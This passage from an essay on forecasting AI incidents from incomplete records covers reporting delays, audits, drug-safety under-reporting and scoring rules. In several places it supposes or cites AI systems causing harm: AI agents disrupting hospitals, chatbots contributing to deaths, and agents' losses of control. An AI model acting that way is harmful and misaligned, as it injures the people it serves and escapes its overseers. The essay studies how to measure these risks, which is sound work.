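| February | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| March | 9 | 7 | Not yet known | 16 |
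| April | 10 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 10 |

The apparent halving of incidents since February is probably due to delayed disclosure. Of the 40 incidents from January and February, 20 (50%) became public in the month they occurred and 32 (80%) by the end of the next month. Dividing April's 10 incidents by 0.5 and March's 16 by 0.8 gives an estimated 20 for each month.

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version that also uses the incomplete months and estimates uncertainty from its past errors. On British norovirus data, the method's 90% intervals contained the final counts 90% of the time. The paper's software includes an extra adjustment for rare incidents, which is needed because dividing zero by any percentage still gives zero.

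A batch of late filings can make the corrected totals unreliable. Suppose a company discovers a fault in its systems and in April files 20 late reports of February incidents. February's last entry rises from 6 to 26, and only 33% of the incidents in the two complete months now seem to have become public without delay. The corrected totals for March and April rise from 20 to 30 each. If the company has fixed the fault, those totals are too high, because the unusual delay won't happen again. If the fault continued into March, many more reports could still arrive than the table suggests. Tesla's late crash reports would create this problem for anyone applying the method to NHTSA's files.

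News-based databases also add old events in batches. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, saved weekly copies of a database of political violence and studied its African events. The count for one week in June 2024 was 445 at the end of that month and 870 by late December. About 84% of events appeared within 20 weeks, and about 90% within 100 weeks. Bulk uploads of old events caused many of the long delays, so the researchers excluded them. This makes sense for measuring ordinary delays, but a forecaster then has to allow separately for possible bulk uploads.

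Razakason and colleagues also found that deadlier events entered the database sooner and events in more restrictive countries tended to enter later. A single delay table for all AI incidents would therefore mislead if the mix of incidents changed. Delays can also change over time, and *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* warns that ignoring this can severely bias the estimate.

Even a perfect delay correction estimates only how many reports will eventually appear. A harmful conversation that a chatbot user never reports has no reporting delay to measure. The method can therefore help estimate the chance that an incident is disclosed in time, but not the chance that it is detected or attributed.

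### Checking a company's files

An audit compares the incidents in a company's internal records with those it reported. If the records contain 200 reportable incidents and the company reported 150 of them, its reporting rate is 75%. Unlike capture-recapture, an audit doesn't require two independent lists, but the auditor has to see all the relevant files.

According to Honda's summary of an outside audit, the company failed to report 1,729 written claims or notices of injuries and deaths to NHTSA between July 2003 and June 2014. Staff often left out the date a claim arrived, which the program that produced the reports required. Honda called the errors inadvertent but admitted the violation. An NHTSA consent order imposed a $35 million penalty for the missing reports.

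The number of omissions alone doesn't give a reporting rate. If Honda had correctly filed 1,000 claims over those years, it would have reported 37% of the total; if it had filed 10,000, it would have reported 85%. Comparing OpenAI's 19 published cases with more than 80 losses of control provides both numbers needed for a rough audit.

Auditors can also estimate the disclosure rate from a random sample of agent sessions. If they find 10 incidents and the company had disclosed three of them, the estimate is 30%. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Narrowing it may require reading thousands of sessions, because most contain no incident.

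An audit usually can't find incidents the company never detected. NHTSA partly addressed this in its audit of Tesla by also asking about faults in the systems that supply crash data. Auditors of an AI developer would similarly need to check whether the developer's monitoring was working.

### What drug safety has learned

Drug safety is a useful comparison because doctors and patients have been reporting suspected side effects of medicines for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared ordinary reports with a more intensive search for reactions. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, so the reporting rate r was 0.06. In the middle half of the studies, r ranged from 0.02 to 0.18.

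Under-reporting was high even for serious drug reactions. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious reactions. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

Later evidence shows that r can vary widely even among dangerous reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases reached the national monitoring programme. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of cases among 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A specialist hospital may report an unusually high share of its cases, so its rate could be a poor estimate for a whole country.

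To compare sources that cover different numbers of people, researchers need to know the amount of use. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) divided the number of voluntarily reported reactions to two kinds of eye drops by the number of daily doses sold, then compared this rate with the rate from a study that actively looked for reactions. An AI equivalent would compare public complaints per million conversations with harms per million in a monitored sample, but developers rarely publish the figures for either.

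The 94% figure does not apply directly to AI. Robotaxi companies have sensors and a legal duty to report, whereas the drug studies measured systems that relied on people to send in reports. Journalists are also more likely to cover an AI failure than a rash from a familiar medicine. Other AI incidents may be missed more often than drug reactions, because doctors know which drugs a patient takes and have an established place to report reactions, while relatives may not know that someone used a chatbot.

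Serious harm can go unreported even when trained professionals encounter it, either because they don't report what they suspect or because they don't recognise the harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, of whom 38% admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Among the 55 who had never reported one, 43 indicated that they had never recognised a reaction. Easier forms might help the first group, but not those who had never recognised a reaction to report.

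### Estimating attribution

None of these methods can count incidents whose AI cause nobody recognized. If a hospital blames an ordinary software fault for damage done by an AI agent, the event will be missing from every list of AI incidents. The rate at which AI incidents are attributed to other causes must therefore be estimated separately.

One approach is to give the same case files to two people who work independently. Suppose they read 100 files, agree in 20 cases that AI contributed and agree in 60 that it did not. In the other 20, each says yes in 10 cases where the other says no. They agree 80% of the time, but two people who each said yes at random in 30% of cases would agree 58% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

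κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The disagreement may be more useful to a forecaster than the score. The number of incidents attributed to AI is 20 if both coders have to agree and 40 if either one is enough, so the attribution rule alone could double the count.

Two coders can agree and still be wrong, because they may rely on the same mistaken police report. We also have little evidence on how well coders agree about AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model with human assessors on two questions and found that its answers fell within the humans' range. They describe the test as a sanity check because it was small. It also tested whether incidents matched a definition, which is easier than working out what caused them.

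Where there are no usable data, experts can give a range, with reasons for the low and high values. It helps to ask them about detection, attribution and disclosure separately, since an expert on hospital computers may know little about how hospitals deal with the press. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining when the experts can't agree or when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. Averaging the answers in such cases would produce a number that looks precise but has almost no evidence to support it.

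### Ranges for three harms

The ranges below are judgments rather than measurements. Each applies to an event in the United States and a particular kind of record. The product of the three steps is r, and the last column gives 1/r, assuming the recorded events are genuine.

| Harm and record | Detection | Attribution | Timely disclosure | r | Real events per recorded event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
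| A robotaxi collision injures someone, and NHTSA's ADS file shows an injury crash within six months | 0.95–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.80–0.95 | 1.05–1.25 |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's death, and a news report or lawsuit says so within two years | 0.20–0.60 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.02–0.29 | 3–50 |
| Hackers secretly use AI in a successful cyberattack, and a credible public source says so within a year | 0.30–0.80 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.002–0.12 | 8–500 |

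The robotaxi range is high because the cars have sensors, the companies must report incidents, and the record only has to show that the automated system was on. The main gaps in the record are injuries the company never learns about, such as neck pain that a passenger first notices the next day, and reports that leave the severity unknown.

A chatbot-related death can go unrecorded at any stage between the death and its entry in an incident database. Even relatives who find the conversations have to judge whether the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. The upper end of the range is as high as 0.29 because lawyers and journalists now look for these cases. The 15% reporting rate for specific serious drug reactions falls inside the range but supports it only weakly, because doctors and relatives recognise and report harm differently.

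The errors in the three values are probably related, since relatives who search a phone thoroughly are also more likely to conclude that the chatbot contributed and to sue. The low values could therefore easily occur together, and so could the high ones. If the errors were unrelated, multiplying the three low values could make the range unrealistically wide. Some lawsuits may also wrongly blame a chatbot, and if many of the recorded cases were false, the range of 3 to 50 deaths per recorded case would be too high.

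The cyberattack range is the least certain. Victims often discover an intrusion eventually, but malicious code can look much the same whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The developer of the AI model may have better evidence, because it can examine the attackers' accounts. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, on what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. But attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no account to examine, and many victims prefer not to disclose attacks.

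Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks, partly because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. The top of the range for r here is more than 60 times the bottom, not far below their limit of 100, so a forecaster could reasonably decline to estimate the true number of attacks from the public record. Developers and victims could improve the estimate by giving their lists of suspected attacks to a trusted third party. The overlap between the lists would allow a capture-recapture estimate of attacks that used the developers' own services, but not of those that used downloaded models.

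## Scoring forecasts and writing questions when the record is incomplete

A forecaster who has estimated r still has to decide which probability to enter on the platform. In the earlier hospital example, an AI agent has a 30% chance of causing a disruption, but the question has only a 9.8% chance of resolving YES. If p is the chance of a YES and q is the forecast, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

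The first part is about 0.088 whatever the forecast. A forecast of 9.8% adds nothing to it, while a forecast of 30% adds 0.202², or about 0.041.

| Forecast | Expected score against the record | Expected score against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| 9.8% | 0.088 | 0.251 |

Lower scores are better, so the two columns rank the forecasts in opposite orders. A platform can calculate only the scores against the record. If someone forecasts 30% on a hundred questions like this, about ten will resolve YES, and the forecaster will appear to have overestimated the risk even though they were right about the hospitals.

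That is fair if everyone understands that the question is about the record, but misleading if readers take 9.8% as the risk to hospitals or a good score as proof that a forecaster understands that risk.

A run of NOs is similarly weak evidence that forecasters have exaggerated a danger. Suppose one analyst puts the risk at 30% and another at 5%, and ten independent questions of this kind all resolve NO. With a perfect record, that result would be 21 times as likely if the lower estimate were right. With r at 0.28 and f at 0.02, it would be only twice as likely, and it would take about 44 NOs in a row to match the evidence of ten from a perfect record.

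### Correcting scores for known errors

If a platform knows r and f, it can adjust its scores so that on average they equal the scores a perfect record would have produced. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a formula that Natarajan and colleagues devised in 2013 for training machine-learning models on wrongly labelled data. Let S₁ be the ordinary Brier score that a forecast would get if the event happened, and S₀ the score it would get if the event didn't happen. The corrected scores are then:

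After a YES: [(1 − f) × S₁ − (1 − r) × S₀] / (r − f)

After a NO: [r × S₀ − f × S₁] / (r − f)

In the hospital example, r − f is 0.26, which gives these results:

| Forecast | Ordinary score after YES | Ordinary score after NO | Corrected score after YES | Corrected score after NO | Corrected score on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.210 |
| 9.8% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.04 | −0.05 | 0.251 |

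With the correction, the average scores match those calculated from what actually happened, so 30% is again the better forecast. It gives a YES much more weight because each recorded disruption represents several unrecorded ones.

However, the corrected scores are far more erratic. Liu and colleagues show that the variance grows with the inverse square of r − f, so here the standard deviation is nearly four times that of the ordinary scores. The 30% forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 80 questions with a perfect record, but would need about 510 with the corrected scores. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that around 100 questions are enough to reliably separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones under ordinary scoring, and the original Good Judgment Project took nine months to collect that many. A platform is unlikely ever to have 510 comparable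 questions about AI agents in hospitals.

The formula works poorly when few events reach the record. If r were 0.05, a YES would give the 30% forecaster a corrected score of about 13, although an ordinary Brier score can't exceed 1. If r equalled f, the formula would divide by zero, because a YES would be equally likely whether or not the event had happened. Liu and colleagues suggest giving everyone a score of zero when the estimated denominator is close to zero. This keeps the scores within bounds, but the questions with the worst records then can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

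The platform also needs an accurate value of r. If it assumed 0.20 when the truth was 0.28, forecasters would get their best expected score by entering 43% rather than 30%. If it assumed 0.40, their best answer would be 21%. Plausible values of r for chatbot-related deaths range from 0.02 to 0.29, so a platform that corrected its scores on such a question would mostly reward forecasters for agreeing with its guess at r.

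The correction can fail even with the right average if some forecasters know more about a particular case. It assumes that, given whether the event happened, errors in the record are independent of what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who learned that the hospitals delete their logs every week might put r at 0.05 for those hospitals. If the platform still used 0.28, that forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting about 3.5%, even while believing the risk was 30%.

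Liu and colleagues also offer a method for unknown error rates. The platform uses a randomly chosen forecaster's answer as a stand-in for the outcome, and estimates how often such answers are wrong from how often one, two or three forecasters say YES on the same questions. The method needs many similar questions and forecasters whose errors are independent, and the platform must know whether YES or NO is more often the true answer.

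Surrogate scoring has worked well on ordinary questions. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, tested an early version on more than 1,000 people's forecasts of over 100 geopolitical events, and the estimated scores came close to the true Brier scores. Liu and colleagues later tested the method on 14 datasets, again with good results. But seven of those datasets came from forecasting competitions, where the majority's answer was right on 86% to 96% of questions and so made a good stand-in for the outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the method to predictions about scientific studies, explains that, under some assumptions, the method can estimate the stand-in and its error rates from the participants' predictions.

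Those assumptions are harder to satisfy for AI incidents, because experienced forecasters have learned to predict what the record will show. If most of them enter 9.8%, their consensus is a proxy for what the public will hear about, and no calculation on those answers can recover the 30%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Peer-based scoring tests how well forecasters predict each other's judgments, so it does not depend on the incident record. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends also using this method, arguing that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, where feedback is slow and the stakes are extreme. Feedback will also be slow for some of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts of AI-driven disasters, which run to 2050.

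Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested one such method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast closely. If everyone expects the other group to research the question properly, a forecaster's best guess at that median is usually their best guess at the truth.

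In the first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered each person a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

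This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a respected panel as to match the facts. But all ten outcomes had reliable public figures, so the experiment couldn't test whether forecasters can estimate how often something happens when most cases go unrecorded.

In the second experiment, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled forecast of total deaths was much less impressive:

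| Year | Median forecast in August 2020 | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | About 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

A forecaster who had correctly expected more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 would probably have lost prize money because their forecast was so far from the other team's. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could make the same mistake without communicating. Forecasters of AI incidents share a much smaller body of evidence, and if a company has redacted the important facts, both teams will lack them.

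The method also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. A large team wouldn't help with an incident in a company's confidential files, because people outside the company have almost no chance of finding it. An employee who knew about the incident would get a better score by forecasting as if it had never happened.

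Forecasters can also settle on a low-effort answer that they expect everyone else to give, or collude with a friend on the other team. In a survey after the second experiment, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. These results are fairly reassuring, but the participants had reputations to protect.

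*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market in which forecasters take turns. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts and enters a new one, after which the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome, and the market pays each earlier forecaster according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

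For example, if a forecaster moves the market from 10% to 25% and it ends at 30%, the payment is:

0.30 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) + 0.70 × ln(0.75 / 0.90) = 0.147

The forecaster would have lost 0.170 by moving the forecast to 5% instead. People who enter near the end get a flat fee, because they would otherwise have a reason to mislead the last person. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% earns much more by claiming 99%, since the next person knows almost nothing and accepts the claim. If enough well-informed people forecast between a liar and the last person, the lie has little influence on the final forecast.

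Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have information that is independent given the truth. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, though it earns no reward. They say experiments with real forecasters are the most important next step.

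*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market that correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of attempts to replicate scientific results. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their bets. Their accuracy is therefore no evidence that a market works when traders know it will settle at its own final prices.

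The assumption that forecasters have independent information is the hardest to defend for AI incidents. Forty forecasters who have all read the same mistaken police report are no better informed than one. Peer-based scoring is most useful when many people have different evidence, which is rarely true when one company holds nearly all of it.

### Question designs and their costs

Question writers can do more than scoring rules to reduce the problem. One option is to ask both whether an event will happen and whether a named body will publish a finding about it. Suppose a forecaster answers 30% and 9.8% for a hospital disruption, and allows a 2% chance that the body will publish a finding if no disruption occurs. Readers can then work out that the forecaster expects 28% of real disruptions to reach the record. Two forecasters who disagree can see whether they differ on the likelihood of a disruption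 or of its disclosure. However, asking both questions takes twice the work, and someone still has to find out whether the event happened. If the platform resolves both from the same news search, both answers will depend on what was reported.

A later resolution date allows time for slow reports while keeping the original deadline for the event. However, forecasters wait longer for their scores and any prize money. A platform can make the wait easier by issuing a provisional ruling at the usual time and a final one later. It should be willing to overturn a provisional YES as well as a NO, or the extra time will correct missed events but not false attributions.

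A named panel of experts who examine the evidence and vote is often the best way to settle questions of causation. If three panellists are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all rely on one faulty report, the majority is no better than a single member. Panels might also need days for each case, rather than the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus allows.

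A platform could keep costs down by sending the panel only ten out of a hundred questions, chosen at random after forecasting closes. Forecasters wouldn't know which ten, so they would have a reason to predict the truth on all hundred. But the scores would depend heavily on those ten questions, and forecasters might start predicting the panellists' known opinions instead.

A question writer can guard against changes to a dataset by stating that the reporting rules in force on the opening date will apply until resolution, but this works only if someone still collects the necessary data. When NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, its new files no longer included those crashes, so nobody could keep applying the old rules. Asking only about deaths or air-bag deployments is safer, but it leaves out minor crashes.

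Annulment is the fairest response when a source disappears and no substitute exists, but it can bias the results. Suppose a platform has 100 questions on whether a company's safety record will get worse. It gets worse in 20 cases, and in half of those the company stops publishing its figures. Annulling those 10 questions leaves 90, of which 10 resolve YES, or 11% instead of 20%. Question writers should therefore name a fallback source in advance, and platforms should publish annulments with their other results so that readers can look for this pattern.

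### Rewriting the question about the crash

The question about the invented crash was "Will an automated driving system cause an injury to a pedestrian in the United States by 30 June, according to a US federal agency?" It set one deadline for both the injury and the finding, and it didn't define "cause" or specify which agency counts. A better version for 2027 would separate the injury from the finding.

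*Occurrence question: Will an automated driving system contribute to an injury that sends a pedestrian to hospital in the United States between 1 January and 30 June 2027?*

- "Automated driving system" has the meaning given in NHTSA's crash-reporting order on 1 January 2027, even if NHTSA changes it later. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.
- The system contributed if a careful human driver in its place would probably have prevented the injury or made it less severe. Mistakes by the pedestrian, a safety operator or a remote worker do not rule this out.
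- Three panellists, whom the platform names before forecasting opens, decide by majority vote. None may have financial ties to a company that makes or operates automated vehicles.
- The panel uses NHTSA's crash files, NTSB documents, police and court records, news reports and any evidence that companies provide. If NHTSA stops publishing its files, the panel uses the other sources.
- Forecasting closes on 30 June 2027. The panel makes a provisional ruling on 31 December 2027 and a final one on 31 December 2029, and may change its answer in either direction.
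- The question resolves YES if at least one injury qualifies. It resolves NO if none does and the panel had enough evidence to judge at least 80% of the possible cases it found. Otherwise the platform annuls it.

*Finding question: By 31 December 2029, will the NTSB name the design or performance of an automated driving system in the probable cause or contributing factors of a crash that sent a pedestrian to hospital in the United States between 1 January and 30 June 2027?*

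- A published synopsis of a board decision counts. Preliminary reports, docket documents and numbered findings do not.
- The question resolves NO if the NTSB has published no such statement by the deadline, whatever the panel decides on the occurrence question.

If the invented crash took place on 2 June 2027, the original question would resolve NO four weeks later. In December the panel might still have only a redacted report and be unable to judge the case. A year later, the investigators' conclusion that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian would very probably lead to a final YES on the occurrence question. The answer to the finding question would depend on where the board put that conclusion. In the Tempe case, the board mentioned the software's failure only in a numbered finding, which would not be enough for a YES.

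The rewritten question is long, needs a paid panel for three years, and uses an arbitrary 80% threshold. Missing evidence can annul a NO but not a YES, which makes YES more common among scored questions. Thousands of driverless taxis now operate on American roads, so forecasters might also put the occurrence question close to 100%. In that case, a question about how many injuries the panel will find would be more informative.

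### Recorded events or real ones?

Some forecasters would argue that recorded events are the right thing to predict. Governments and courts can respond only to what they know about. Waymo's school-bus recall followed a media report and a count by Texas officials, and California sued OpenAI over a break-in that had already become public. Someone who wants to predict the next law, lawsuit or fall in a company's share price should care about the 9.8% chance that a disruption will become public. Anyone can also check a forecast about the record, while a forecaster who gives a 30% risk of something unobservable may never have to admit a mistake.

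The true rate matters more for safety decisions. Suppose a hospital group could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent a $10 million disruption. At a 30% risk, the expected loss is $3 million and the safeguard is clearly worth buying. At 9.8%, the forecast for recorded events, the expected loss is $980,000 and the group would narrowly decide against it. That would be an expensive mistake, because the disruption would cost just as much if nobody outside the hospital ever heard about it.

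Recorded incidents are also a poor guide to whether a policy works. A disclosure law can increase the number of recorded incidents, so a legislator who relied on that number could conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous. If regulators used forecasts of recorded incidents to decide which companies to inspect, a company could avoid inspections by disclosing less.

The true rate is therefore the better target for anyone deciding how much protection to buy or require, even though platforms can score it only roughly. Forecasts of recorded events are still useful because they are easier to score and can show who understands how institutions behave. But a forecaster who is good at predicting NTSB findings may know little about how often AI agents disrupt hospitals, so a safety team should ask for separate evidence before relying on that person's risk estimate.
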